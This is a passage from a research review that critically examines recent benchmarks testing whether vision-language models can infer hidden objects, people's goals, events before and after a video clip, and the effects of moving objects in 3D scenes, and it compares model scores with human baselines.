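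The task has only 30 questions, so each score is uncertain by roughly 17 points either way. The scores are precise enough to show that the models did worse than people, but not to rank the two Gemini models. Bang and Song acknowledge that the task is small and attribute this to the two to three weeks it took to make each video by hand.

The scores in the two columns are surprisingly close. If GPT-5.2 could answer 35.3% of the questions and guessed evenly on the rest, it should have scored about 55% with options (0.353 + 0.647 × 0.307). It scored 38.0%, which suggests that some of the wrong options were very plausible. They may describe activities that suit other rooms on the tour, and a model that miscounted the rooms would pick those. Alternatively, the language model that graded the written answers may have been too lenient.

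Bang and Song's analysis supports the first explanation. They checked whether four of the models could give the order of the rooms and, if so, whether the models remembered the objects in the right room. Most failures were in ordering the rooms. The models were much better at ordering objects, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 93.3% on questions about which of several objects appeared first. Keeping count of rooms may be harder because the model has to decide where one room ends and the next begins.

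Inferring the activity is comparatively easy. A room with a stove and a sink is suitable for cooking almost wherever they stand, so a model that recalls the right objects doesn't need their arrangement. The task therefore mainly tests memory, and a low score doesn't show that a model is unable to infer what rooms are for.

Whether a particular person could cook there depends much more on the layout. The stove may be behind a table that leaves too little space for a wheelchair, or the pans may be on a shelf that a child can't reach. In *SceneTeract* (March 2026), Maillard, Engelmann and colleagues built a program that checks this in 3D models of furnished rooms. It describes the user by five properties: the width needed to pass, eye height, shoulder height, length of reach, and whether the user walks or uses wheels.

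The program works in two stages. First, a VLM breaks the activity into simple steps. To watch television, the user might go to the remote control, pick it up, go to the couch, sit down and look at the screen. Then the program tests each step against the geometry of the room. To open a cabinet, for example, the user must pass four tests in order:

1. A path wide enough for the user leads to the cabinet.
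2. The cabinet is within reach from somewhere on that path.
3. The handle is within reach too.
4. There is enough free space in front for the door to swing open.

The activity is possible only if every step passes.

The reach test measures the distance from a person's shoulder to the object, so the answer can depend on the user. Suppose a book is 1.8 metres above the floor and 0.4 metres behind the front edge of a shelf, and two people can each reach 0.7 metres from the shoulder. If the first stands at the edge with shoulders at 1.4 metres, the distance is √(0.4² + 0.4²), or 0.57 metres, and the book is within reach. If the second sits there in a wheelchair with shoulders at 1.0 metres, the distance is √(0.8² + 0.4²), or 0.89 metres, and the book is out of reach. A model could not work this out just by naming the objects in the room.

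Maillard and colleagues tested VLMs against the program's judgments. Even for the strongest models, confident judgments about what was possible differed systematically from what the geometry allowed. This fits how such models learn. Their training text associates watching television with a couch and a remote control, so a model may judge the activity possible just because both are present. When the researchers rewarded a VLM during training for agreeing with the program, its judgments improved.

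The answer key depends on the plan that the first stage produces, so it can be wrong when the plan misses another way to do the task. For example, if the plan requires a remote control that is out of reach, the program reports that the user can't watch television, even if the user could press a power button on the set. A model that correctly answered that the user could watch television would be marked wrong. The verdicts on single steps avoid this problem, because "Can this user reach the remote control?" has one answer in a given room.

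### Same objects, different arrangement

These tests differ greatly in whether the answer depends on the layout or only on which objects are there.

| Test | Does the answer change if the same objects are rearranged? | Models tested |
|---|---|---|
| Lopez-Brau and colleagues, crumbs in a room | Yes, since only the positions of crumbs, doors and walls vary | None, only people |
| Wu and colleagues, who took the snack | Usually, when the pictures are informative | GPT-4V, and GPT-4 from text |
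| Jin and colleagues, who will do it | Sometimes, but the residents' actions matter more | GPT-4 from text |
| Tan and colleagues, past actions | Often not, since object names give most of the score | CLIP, ViLA and others |
| Bang and Song, activity in a remembered room | Rarely, unless objects move to another room | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and others |
| Maillard and colleagues, feasibility for a user | Yes, and also if the user changes | Leading VLMs of early 2026 |

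Recent evidence therefore suggests that VLMs neglect the arrangement when inferring what people could do. There is much less evidence on whether they can infer what people did. The only test in the table that gave a VLM pictures of traces left in a home used 20 scenarios and a model from 2023. Testing VLMs on the crumb rooms would be an easy next step, because these are simple drawings with known answers, and people's slider responses provide a full set of probabilities to compare with a model's. A current VLM might well do better than GPT-4V did, given how much visual reasoning has improved since then.

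Simple drawings would still leave out much of what makes the desk hard to interpret. In the crumb rooms, the possible goals are marked and the only trace is obvious. At the desk, a viewer has to think of possible explanations and decide which details matter, since the angle of the chair may mean something but the angle of the mug probably doesn't. A test of this would need pairs of photographs showing the same objects, as left by someone taking a short break and by someone going home.

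Better performance would also reduce privacy. Someone who shares a photograph of an empty room may check it for faces and documents, but the inferences in this section require neither. The ordinary objects on the reception desk, for example, suggest that its owner is anxious and short of work. Tan and colleagues list elderly care and health monitoring among the uses of their method, where the purpose is to know what a resident has been doing. Wrong inferences can also harm people. An employer's camera system that treated the most likely explanation as fact could record that someone had gone home early when that person was on the phone in the next room.

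## Can models infer unseen facts from the people in a scene?

A photograph of a desk contains better evidence of unseen facts if the laptop's owner is still there than if it shows only a chair and a mug. Someone who leans over the back of the desk and looks down has probably dropped something, and their gaze shows roughly where it fell. People's positions can also suggest what just happened and what they are about to do. Four benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 test such inferences, and the simplest only requires models to say where something is.

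### Finding a ball that someone has erased

In *Spot The Ball*, Balamurugan, Wu and colleagues (2025) adapted a newspaper puzzle. They took 150 frames from soccer, volleyball and basketball videos, used an image generator to replace the ball with plausible background, and laid a 6-by-10 grid over each frame. The task is to name the square where the ball was.

One player's gaze shows only the direction of the ball. If two players are watching the ball from different places, it should be near the point where their lines of sight cross, and a player's raised arms can help narrow down its location. Moving the players would change the inferred location, so this is an inference from layout.

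An answer counts as correct if the ball covered any part of the chosen square. The ball touched just over two of the 60 squares on average, so a random guess would be right about 4% of the time. Fifty people per sport made three guesses for each picture. Their accuracy ranged from 20% in soccer to 34% in basketball, while no model got above 17% in any sport. The low human scores show that people often can't work out the ball's exact square from the players.

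Balamurugan and colleagues report the average distance in pixels between the guesses and the ball, so a near miss scores better than a distant one. They also report how far the ball was from the middle of the picture, which shows roughly how well someone would do by always pointing there.

| | Soccer | Volleyball | Basketball |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 113 | 72 | 69 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 136 | 143 | 128 |
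| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 139 | 152 | 132 |
| Always the middle of the picture | about 123 | about 188 | about 163 |

In soccer, both models did worse than always guessing the middle, and people did only slightly better than that. The models beat this baseline in the other two sports, so they used something in the picture, possibly little more than the players' positions. About 90% of the models' guesses were close to a player, compared with 65% to 75% of people's guesses and 52% of the actual balls. This tendency hurts accuracy in volleyball, where the ball is usually in the air between players.

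Balamurugan and colleagues also say that models favor the center of the picture, but their numbers don't support this well. In just four of the twelve combinations of model and sport, the model chose central squares more often than the ball was there, while people did so in all three sports.

Telling the models to consider where the players were looking did not reliably help. It reduced Gemini's average error in basketball from 132 to 119 pixels but slightly raised GPT's in soccer. When the models first answered questions about each player's position, pose and gaze, they mentioned gaze more often in their explanations, but their guesses were no more accurate overall.

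These results are weak evidence about current models. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash were small or dated even in November 2025, and the other two models tested, Llama 3.2 11B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, were smaller still. The average errors for Llama and Qwen are also within two pixels of each other in all nine combinations of sport and prompt, including 272.6 and 271.5 in a condition where both did very badly. Two unrelated models are unlikely to have such similar errors, so one model's answers may have been recorded under both names. Balamurugan and colleagues presented the benchmark with the same headline scores in 2026 at CVPR, a major computer vision conference.

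### Relations that a film leaves between its shots

Film directors rely on viewers to make inferences like these. One film clip cuts between a cat looking up as it talks to a wolf, the wolf looking down, and a horse standing to the left of the cat. A viewer can conclude that the wolf is above the horse without seeing the two together.

Swetha, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *VRR-QA*, collected about 1,000 multiple-choice questions of this kind, each about a different clip. They released a first version in June 2025 as *ImplicitQA*. The best model they tested, OpenAI's o3, scored 64.1%. The human baseline in *VRR-QA* is 83.0%, but it comes from one non-expert who spent about a minute on each question.

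Newer models have closed part of the gap. *Answer Self-Consistency with Margin-Triggered Question Re-Arbitration* (Miyazawa and Okuno, June 2026) reported scores of 68.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 70.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash on a slightly larger version of the test. Running Gemini 3.1 Pro ten times and taking the most common answer raised its score to 72.7%. Progress was very uneven across question types.

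| What the question is about | Questions | o3 | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships between characters | 29 | 86.2% | 100.0% |
| Causes and motives | 82 | 85.4% | 92.2% |
| What a character or camera can see | 41 | 78.0% | 74.6% |
| Direction of movement | 91 | 71.4% | 71.4% |
| Nearer and farther | 266 | 55.3% | 56.4% |
| Left and right | 161 | 50.3% | 55.2% |

Models may do better on questions about people than on questions about space because many of the clips come from well-known films. A model that recognizes a film may already know the characters' relationships and motives. In one example, GPT-4.1 called two animated characters Po and Master Shifu, although the question referred to one of them only as a red panda. Knowing the plot of *Kung Fu Panda* doesn't help a model work out who is standing to the left of whom in a particular shot. The scores would look much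 the same whether models remembered relationships from the films or inferred them from behavior, so a fair test of inference needs unfamiliar people.

*Perception First* (Alavi, 2026) argues that the remaining errors are failures of perception rather than reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 47 of 180 questions wrong, and its written reasoning on them was almost always valid but started from a false premise, such as the wrong character being in front. Alavi then wrote a prompt that guided the model through depth cues, such as which object blocks which. The prompt lowered the model's score on a separate set of 172 questions from 81.2% to 75.4%, which suggests that the model did not lack a procedure for judging depth.

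The argument depends on what counts as perception. When two characters never share a shot, viewers have to infer which is farther away. A model that gets this wrong has failed at the inference the question tests, even if the reasoning it writes afterwards is logical. That reasoning may also differ from how the model reached its answer.

*Question-Aware Evidence Ledgers for Video Relational Reasoning* (Ou, Qi and Ma, 2026) reports the highest score on these 172 questions, 92.95%. GPT-5.5 scored 71.9% on its own. Ou and colleagues then had it fill in a structured record for certain kinds of question, with details such as which character the question was about and whose point of view defined "left". Other programs supplied object detections, depth estimates and transcripts of the dialogue. A new answer replaced the original only if the evidence met strict rules.

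This is well above the human baseline, but the method may do worse on new clips. Ou and colleagues measured the gain from each addition on the same 172 questions, so they could have chosen additions that happened to suit those questions. In a check on 200 other questions, their strict rule for accepting new answers changed only two answers. Both changes were correct, but would raise the score on that set by only one point, compared with 21 points on the test.

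### What happened before the clip, and what comes after it

*SCP* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can infer the missing part of a video. Its benchmark, SCP-Bench, has 2,500 multiple-choice questions about 1,181 clips, most of them from sports and everyday life. For each question, an annotator chose where to cut the clip. In 2,037 questions, the model sees the part before the cut and must infer what happens after it. In the other 463, it sees the later part and must infer what happened before.

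In one clip, a child on a swing has just reached the point closest to the camera. Qwen3-VL rated it very plausible that the child would keep moving forward. GPT-5 detected that the swing was slowing down and rejected that option.

People scored 89.6% overall in this March 2026 study. GPT-5 was the best of the 23 models with 66.2%, followed by Qwen3-VL-235B with 61.0%. GPT-5 had written the first drafts of the questions and all the wrong options, which could have raised or lowered its score. It was 33 points behind people on "planning" questions, which ask what someone is about to do and are the closest to intention. This was its largest gap on any of the eight question types. It was only two points behind on questions about objects' relative sizes, which don't change during a clip.

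Models did better at inferring earlier events than later ones. Zhao and colleagues suggest that reasoning from a known outcome is easier than anticipating an unknown one. This is plausible because an event usually leaves traces, while the same moment can lead to several futures. But the two sets of questions partly concern different clips, and one set may be easier. A fairer comparison would use the same cut for both tasks, showing a model the footage on one side and asking equally specific questions about the other.

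Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning limits models more than perception does. They tested this by showing some models the hidden part of the clip, where the answer is visible, so those models didn't have to predict it.

| | Visible part only (the normal test) | Hidden part only | Whole clip | No video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 47.5% | 55.0% | 54.6% | 42.0% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 50.5% | 58.6% | 57.0% | 44.7% |
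| MiniCPM-V-4.5 | 43.8% | 43.7% | 52.7% | 43.3% |

They point out that two of the three models improved when they could see the answer, and that models generally did worse when a written description replaced the video. But even with the whole clip in view, these models scored only 53% to 57%, while people scored almost 90% without seeing the hidden part. If prediction were the main difficulty, removing the need for it should have brought the models close to human scores. For models of this size, the results are more consistent with a failure to understand the video than with a failure to predict.

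The last column also shows that, in the normal test, these models scored only 0.5 to 5.8 points higher with the video than with the text alone. Playing the clip backwards lowered their scores by at most two points. They did as well or slightly better when shown only the frame at the cut instead of the whole visible part. Their accuracy also stayed about the same whether the event was less than two seconds away or more than five, although a real forecast should get less reliable with time. These small models were probably choosing whichever outcome sounded typical for the kind of scene. Zhao and colleagues did not run these checks on GPT-5, whose higher score could reflect more real prediction.

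Four small models seemed to do much better when they received GPT-5's description of what would happen next along with the clip. They scored between 59.8% and 61.7% on a simpler subset of the questions, compared with their usual 43.8% to 50.5%. Such different models probably scored so similarly because they were all taking their answers from GPT-5.

SCP-Bench has "causal" in its name but contains no explicit interventions. Every question is about what actually happened before or after the cut, and none asks what would have happened if a defender had stood somewhere else. A model can therefore do well on association alone, the lowest rung of Pearl's ladder. (Stated changes to a scene are the subject of the next section.)

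### What people are trying to do

EscherVerse, the largest of the four benchmarks, has 8,000 questions about short online videos of people and objects in motion, including direct questions about people's goals. Gu, Gong and colleagues released it in January 2026 and later revised it, and the revised paper is *Vision-language models lag human performance on physical dynamics and intent reasoning* (2026). "Intent" here means only a goal that is evident from what the person is doing, because annotators rejected questions that required guesses about private thoughts.

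A VLM wrote the questions, which fall into six categories, and other models and trained people checked them. The table gives scores for the two leading models, for Qwen3-VL-8B, and for Escher-8B, a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that Gu and colleagues trained on 35,963 similar questions.

| Category | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-8B | Escher-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes in an object's shape or state | 73.1% | 68.0% | 60.7% | 56.9% |
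| Actions and intent | 69.5% | 64.7% | 57.4% | 63.6% |
| Changing positions of objects | 57.3% | 53.3% | 44.5% | 49.8% |
| Objects that go out of sight | 56.2% | 52.2% | 49.8% | 47.0% |
| Switching between viewpoints | 54.4% | 50.6% | 43.1% | 47.5% |
| Predictions and hypothetical changes | 54.2% | 50.4% | 44.8% | 48.3% |
| All questions | 57.3% | 53.2% | 46.3% | 49.9% |

The best of the 27 models, Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025), scored 57.26%. Eleven trained annotators averaged 90.62%, with individual scores from 84.81% to 95.14%. The gap is too large to be due to chance. On the true/false questions, where guessing should get about half right, Gemini scored only 60.7% and GPT-5 56.5%.

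Some features of the test affect the size of the gap. Each model received only 16 frames per video, which can miss a quick movement that a person watching the clip would see. The annotators had been trained on the task and its common mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro, however, may have had an advantage over the other models, because it helped check the questions and agreement between strong models counted in a question's favor. The benchmark's 8,000 entries contain only 6,283 distinct combinations of clip and question.

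Training raised Qwen3-VL-8B's overall score by 3.5 points, about 8% of the gap to the human average. Its scores on intent and changing positions rose by more than five points each, but its scores on hidden objects and changes of state fell. Gu and colleagues also report that the trained model, Escher-8B, scored 4.8 points higher than ISI-8B, a model trained on simulated scenes. This lead slightly overstates the gain from training, because ISI-8B scored lower than the untrained Qwen model.

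### Seeing the evidence without drawing the conclusion

A model might fail these questions because it did not see something it needed. To test this, Gu and colleagues paired 200 of the questions with simpler control questions about the same 16 frames. Each control tested whether a model could recognize one thing it needed to answer the main question, such as the presence of a certain object or the action taking place.

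Six of the seven models answered 70.5% to 86.0% of the controls correctly, 32.5 to 50.5 points above their scores on the main questions. For these models, recognizing one needed element was not enough to answer the main questions reliably. The smallest model, Qwen3-VL-2B, answered 40.5% of the controls and 38.0% of the main questions correctly, so it often failed to recognize even the basic elements.

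The models may still have missed evidence rather than reasoned badly, because a main question may depend on several visible facts and the control checks only one. If a question needed four facts and a model recognized each 80% of the time, it would recognize all four in 41% of cases (0.8⁴), assuming its errors were independent. Controls for every needed fact would show how often a model has all the evidence and still answers incorrectly.

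Gu and colleagues also classified 300 wrong answers from three models by type of error. Two raters who did not know which model had given each answer agreed 79.3% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest.

| Type of error | Share of errors |
|---|---|
| Losing track of where or when something happened | 28.8% |
| Using the wrong viewpoint or frame of reference | 23.7% |
| Wrong physical prediction | 14.2% |
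| Failing to see or recognize something | 12.1% |
| Ambiguous question | 9.6% |
| Connecting an action with the wrong goal | 7.4% |
| Not following the answer format | 4.1% |

A video of a surfer gives an example of the second type. When asked what the surfer was facing, models answered the wave or the water, but the correct answer was the shore. They had seen the surfer and the sea but did not use the surfer's body to work out which way the surfer was facing.

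Mistakes about goals make up only about 7% of the errors in the table, but this doesn't show that models are good at inferring goals, because few of the benchmark's questions test this. The published scores are consistent with a total of 662 questions about actions and intent, or 8% of the benchmark, and Gu and colleagues sampled errors in proportion to how often each category produced them. Even if models misread the goal in nearly every intent question they got wrong, these mistakes would still make up only about 7% of the errors.

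For a model that gets half of the benchmark wrong, the 9.6% of errors that come from ambiguous questions would amount to about 5% of all questions. No model should be expected to answer the ambiguous ones correctly except by luck, but they explain only a small part of a 33-point gap.

### Is intent a separate ability?

Gu and colleagues use the term "teleo-spatial intelligence", from the Greek *telos* (goal), to cover both goals and physical movement. If models infer goals with the same abilities they use to follow moving objects, then improving their tracking should also improve how well they infer goals. If the abilities are separate, a model could follow every movement in a kitchen and still fail to infer that someone is making tea.

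Models that did well in one category tended to do well in all six, which at first suggests a single ability. Gu and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the combination of scores that best captures the differences between models. One component accounted for 96.56% of the variance in the category scores, so a single number per model would predict most of its results.

Three models probably inflate this figure. LLaVA-NeXT-Video-7B, Spatial-MLLM and ViCA2-7B scored between 11% and 17% overall and close to 0% on the true/false questions, where guessing would get about half right. They must have had trouble with the answer format or the task as a whole. Including models that fail at everything makes scores in different categories look more correlated. But rank correlations, which are less sensitive to such extremes, were still between 0.75 and 0.96, so there is a real common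 pattern.

However, a correlation across models between inferring goals and tracking objects is weak evidence that both rely on the same ability. Larger models with more training may be better at both tasks even if they do them quite differently, just as children with bigger feet know more words because they are older.

Some videos are harder to follow than others, so Gu and colleagues paired questions about the same video. They tested three models on 50 such pairs. The scores on the two sides differed by 4 to 8 points, and every difference was small enough to be due to chance. However, only 17 of the pairs compared intent with movement. With so few, a difference would be statistically significant only if a model correctly answered at least six more questions of one kind than of the other, a gap of 35 points. Even equal scores would not show that both kinds of question depend on the same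 ability, since two separate abilities can be equally weak.

Training can test more directly whether two abilities are separate. If training on one kind of question helps mostly with that kind, it must differ in some way from the other. Gu and colleagues trained copies of Qwen3-VL-4B on three sets of 1,409 examples: one focused on intent, one with only questions about movement, and one with a random mixture. The sets had the same mix of question formats and correct answers, so a model could not gain an advantage just by learning that "true" was the more common answer. They tested each copy on 486 questions about intent and 486 about movement.

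| Training | Score on intent | Change | Score on movement | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.2% | | 37.7% | |
| Intent-focused | 57.5% | +7.3 | 39.1% | +1.4 |
| Movement only | 54.5% | +4.3 | 43.6% | +6.0 |
| Random mixture | 52.2% | +2.0 | 41.8% | +4.1 |

Each kind of training worked best on its own kind of question. To measure this, take how much more the intent-focused training helped with intent than with movement, and subtract the same difference for the movement-only training:

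(7.30 − 1.44) − (4.32 − 5.97) = 7.51 points

The result would be close to zero if the kind of training made no difference to where the gains appeared. The 95% interval is 3.1 to 12.2 points, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Training on movement also improved performance on intent, by more than half as much as training on intent itself, but training on intent hardly helped with movement. This would make sense if inferring a goal requires following the movement first and then taking a further step. An observer must see which way a person is reaching to tell what they want, but can't work out where the hand went just from knowing what people usually want.

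That reading goes a little beyond the evidence. Gu and colleagues trained each version only twice, with different random starting points, and scores could vary a lot between runs. For intent-focused training, the standard deviation on the intent test was 3.35 points, about as large as its lead over movement-only training. The training and test questions also came from the same process, so a model could have learned how its questions about goals are usually worded and which answers tend to be marked correct. Still, the training result is better evidence than the correlations or the pairs, because it comes from changing one thing and measuring the effect. It suggests that inferring intent depends partly on tracking movement and partly on something that training can improve separately.

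It is still unclear whether the second part is an understanding of people or just familiarity with the questions. Testing the intent-trained model on the erased-ball pictures could help answer this. That test includes no questions about goals, but a model that had learned to work out what players are trying to do should still be better at finding the ball.

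## Can models work out what would follow if an object were moved?

Before a robot slides the laptop along the desk, it needs to predict from the current scene where the laptop will end up and whether the mug will move with it. Researchers mostly test such predictions in VLMs by asking about geometry: where an object would be, how far it would be from others, and what it would hide. Fewer questions involve physical effects such as collisions. Nearly all the questions are about interventions, the second rung of Pearl's ladder of causation.

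### Recover the scene, change it, answer

*SpaceCast-Bench* divides the task into three steps. The model uses the pictures to recover the current state of the scene, S<sub>0</sub>. It applies the stated change T to get a new state, S<sub>1</sub> = F(S<sub>0</sub>, T). Then it answers the question in S<sub>1</sub>.

In one MindEdit-Bench question, Yu and colleagues ask in which direction a bedroom nightstand would be from a sofa if someone moved the nightstand 3.5 metres towards the camera. The coordinates below are invented. They show how many metres each object is to the right of the camera, then how many metres it is in front of the camera.

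1. **Recover the scene.** The sofa is at (0.5, 3.0) and the nightstand is at (2.0, 5.0).
2. **Apply the change.** Moving towards the camera reduces the second number, so the nightstand goes to (2.0, 1.5). The sofa stays where it is.
3. **Answer in the changed scene.** Subtracting the sofa's position gives (2.0 − 0.5, 1.5 − 3.0), or (1.5, −1.5). The nightstand is now to the right of the sofa and nearer the camera.

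Different mistakes lead to different answers:

| Mistake | Resulting answer |
|---|---|
| Judging the nightstand to be 2 metres too far away at the start | To the right |
| Ignoring the move | Away from the camera and to the right |
| Giving the direction of the move instead of the new position | Towards the camera |
| Giving the sofa's direction from the nightstand | Away from the camera and to the left |

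A wrong answer therefore suggests which step failed but doesn't prove it, because a model that overestimated the nightstand's distance by 3.5 metres would give the same answer as one that ignored the move.

### Changes described in words

*Hypo3D* (Mao, Luo and colleagues, February 2025) is an early test of this kind, with 14,885 questions about 7,727 changes to 700 scanned rooms. In a typical change, someone has moved the brown pillow from the bed to the gray couch, and the model might be asked where the coffee table now is in relation to the pillow. The description names the destination, so the model doesn't have to measure anything to apply the change. The model answers in a word or short phrase, which has to match the stored answer after a program has standardized capitals, punctuation and some synonyms.

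GPT-4o did best when it received a map of the room from above with the objects labeled.

| Type of change | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| Adding an object | 50.6% | 89.0% |
| Altering an object's color, material or state | 47.4% | 93.0% |
| Removing an object | 47.4% | 93.0% |
| Replacing an object | 44.2% | 85.0% |
| Moving an object | 40.8% | 95.0% |
| All changes | 45.5% | 91.0% |

People scored highest on questions about moved objects, the type on which GPT-4o scored lowest. Mao and colleagues suggest that these questions are hard for models because moving an object changes many relations between objects. GPT-4o also had trouble recognizing the objects. Without labels on the map, it scored 33.6% overall, slightly below the 35.5% it scored with only a written description of the room.

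Questions about direction were much harder than the rest. With the labeled map, GPT-4o got between 25% and 29% of them right for every type of change, compared with 50% to 59% of the questions about size and distance. On direction questions, it therefore did not do much worse when an object was moved than when one was added or removed.

One likely reason is that GPT-4o didn't work out which side of the map was "left". A map from above can be any way round, so each question comes with a sentence such as "The desk is located to the left of the scene." Without that sentence, "left" has no definite meaning. Yet when Mao and colleagues removed it from 3,495 questions purely about direction, GPT-4o's score fell only from 19.4% to 18.5%. A model that used the sentence should have lost far more without it, though Mao and colleagues present the drop as evidence that the sentence helps models get their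 bearings. Turning the map the right way round beforehand helped more, raising GPT-4o's score on a broader set of direction questions from 26.6% to 32.4%, but most of the errors remained.

### Does the change cause the errors?

Mao and colleagues also tested whether models do worse because they have to imagine a change. They took questions whose answers depend on the change and wrote two answers for each, one for the original room and one for the changed room. For a separate set of questions, the change made no difference to the answer, as when an object is moved and the question is what color it is.

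| Model | Change matters: original room | Change matters: changed room | Change irrelevant: not mentioned | Change irrelevant: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.0% | 33.0% | 57.0% | 52.5% |
| Qwen2-VL-72B | 37.0% | 31.5% | 56.5% | 51.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 33.0% | 29.0% | 52.5% | 49.0% |
| LLaVA-3D-7B | 27.0% | 20.5% | 37.5% | 37.0% |

GPT-4o got 62% of the questions wrong even in the original room, so most of its errors did not come from failing to imagine a change. Mao and colleagues nevertheless conclude from the first pair of columns that models lack the imagination to reason about a changed scene.

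The second pair of columns casts further doubt on their conclusion. For the first three models, mentioning a change lowered performance almost as much when the change was irrelevant as when it mattered. The drop may therefore come from the extra sentence rather than from a failure to update the scene. Adding a sentence about something unrelated, such as the weather, would help separate the two explanations.

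The paper describes the errors on irrelevant changes as severe hallucinations, which is too strong for these results. All the exact-match scores are multiples of half a percent, which suggests about 200 questions per set, so GPT-4o lost a net nine right answers. It may have changed more than nine answers, since some of the new answers could have corrected wrong ones. Even so, it would be hard to rely on a robot that gets confused about a cup's color because someone moved the cup.

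### Changes measured in metres

MindEdit-Bench, from July 2026, gives the model a distance or an angle instead of a destination, so the model has to work out where the object ends up. It sees ordinary photographs instead of a labeled map.

Yu and colleagues took three smartphone photographs of each view of a room, from different positions, in 120 private homes and other indoor spaces that had never appeared in a public dataset. Their software turns the photographs into a scene graph as follows:

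1. Gemini 3.1 Pro looks at all three photographs and lists the objects, so that a lamp has the same name in each.
2. One program estimates how far every point is from the camera and where the camera was. Another traces the outline of each object.
3. The software combines the outlines with the distances to place each object in 3D as a cluster of points. If clusters from different photographs overlap or lie close together and have the same name, it merges them into one object.
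4. It finds flat surfaces such as the floor and tabletops to establish which way is up.

To produce an answer key, a program moves an object's points and recalculates its direction and distance from another object. It discards cases close to the boundary between two answers. Annotators still had to correct about a fifth of the answers, mainly because distances estimated from three photographs are rough. In the two tasks about changes, 67.5% and 69.5% of the questions were right from the start, compared with 64.7% overall.

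In the first of these tasks, spatial editing, the model must predict where an object would be after a move, as with the nightstand. In the second, visibility editing, it sees two photographs and picks the move that would reveal or hide an object in one of them. To do this, it must work out where the object would end up, where that point would appear in the other photograph, and whether anything would block it from view.

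| Model | Spatial editing | Visibility editing | All six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, majority of three | 80.8% | 87.0% | 87.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.9% | 40.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 35.6% | 37.6% | 31.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 28.4% | 24.7% | 22.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.3% | 17.2% | 17.3% |
| Random guessing | 6.7% | about 10% | |

GPT-5.4's scores are misleadingly low because the instructions told models to output one letter and no reasoning. When Yu and colleagues let GPT-5.4 reason step by step first, its overall score rose to 30.1%, and its score on visibility editing rose to 40.8%, slightly above Gemini's. Gemini's overall score rose only to 35.8%. Letting models reason can therefore change their ranking, but the gap between the best model and people persists.

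### Depth, rotation and giving up

Each answer option combines a direction with a distance, so Yu and colleagues could compare accuracy across directions. In spatial editing, models were right 18.0% of the time when the object ended up directly to the left or right of the other one. When it ended up directly in front of or behind the other one, as seen from the camera, they were right only 7.4% of the time, which is barely better than guessing. A picture shows left and right directly, but a model has to infer depth from cues such as size and overlap.

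Models did best, at 24.3%, when the correct answer was diagonal, such as "away from the camera and to the right". This is odd if depth is the problem, since diagonals also involve depth. Models may have preferred diagonal answers, which would raise their score on diagonals and lower it on the other directions. Yu and colleagues don't report how often models gave diagonal answers, which would show whether this happened. They also found a weakness with depth in a task about how the camera had moved, where models identified 39.0% of sideways movements and 29.4% of forward or backward ones.

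Models did better when an object moved in a straight line than when it rotated around another object, like a chair going round a table. In spatial editing, they scored 21.8% on straight moves and 13.5% on rotations. In visibility editing, they scored 16.5% and 8.2%. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to rotation being a harder transformation. However, a rotation also involves an additional object at the center, and a model that misjudges that object's position will get the wrong answer even if it performs the rotation correctly.

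When models got the direction wrong, they tended to choose a neighboring direction rather than the opposite one. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that models have a rough sense of the layout, but models could also make these errors by ignoring the move. In spatial editing, the program moves an object by half its distance from the other object, with a minimum of 20 centimetres. If the two are at similar heights, such a move changes the direction between them by at most about 30°, and each direction covers 45°. (The invented nightstand moved much further relative to its distance from the sofa.) A model that recovered the scene correctly and then ignored the move would therefore give either the right direction or a neighboring one. If objects were spread evenly around each other, it would give the right one more than half the time, though often with the wrong distance. Moves that take an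 object past the other one would better test whether models apply the change at all.

Weaker models also chose "none of the above" too often in visibility editing. It was correct for 14.2% of the questions, but Qwen3-VL-8B chose it 73.0% of the time, InternVL3-8B 88.3% and a spatially trained version of Qwen3-VL-8B 95.1%. All three would have scored higher by choosing it every time. Kimi K2.5, a larger model, also chose it 68.9% of the time. Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate of 14.5% was close to the correct share, though it did not necessarily choose the option on the right questions.

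### Which benchmark was first?

Seventeen months before MindEdit-Bench, Hypo3D included questions about the spatial effects of hypothetically moving objects. In its largest category, objects move to a new position or orientation, and many of the questions are about where things are afterwards. Yu and colleagues don't cite Hypo3D, and they describe MindEdit-Bench as, to their knowledge, the first benchmark on these effects. MindEdit-Bench adds moves of a stated length, ordinary photographs as input, and questions about what a second camera would see.

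Claims to be first are common in this field. A summary of *Hypo3D* for ICML 2025 calls it the first benchmark for reasoning about a 3D scene from a description of how it has changed. *SpaceCast-Bench* and *CausalSpatial* are also described as firsts, each under a slightly different definition of the task. The basic idea is older than all three. *SpaceCast-Bench* itself cites CLEVRER, a 2020 test with counterfactual questions about collisions in synthetic videos.

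### What would hit, fit or fall

Moving the nightstand changes its position, but nothing happens to the sofa. *CausalSpatial*, from January 2026, has questions about what the moving object would do to other things, or what they would do to it. The images are mostly computer-generated, and each question belongs to one of four tasks:

- **Collision.** Would the toy car hit anything on the floor if it drove forward? Which object would someone have to remove to prevent this?
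- **Compatibility.** If the banana dropped into the wooden box, would it fit below the rim?
- **Occlusion.** If the chair moved back by its own length, would the potted orange tree come into view?
- **Trajectory.** If the billiard ball rolled in the direction of the arrow, would any ball go into a pocket?

The answers came from running each movement in a physics simulator, and three people checked them. Level 1 questions are about one pair of objects, and level 2 questions are about several. GPT-5 scored highest of the 15 models in the main comparison, with 54.2% overall, compared with 84.5% for people.

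| Task | GPT-5, level 1 | People, level 1 | GPT-5, level 2 | People, level 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 49.7% | 86.8% | 40.9% | 78.6% |
| Compatibility | 61.9% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 97.2% |
| Occlusion | 59.3% | 92.5% | 63.0% | 97.5% |
| Trajectory | 54.2% | 82.5% | 65.0% | 62.5% |

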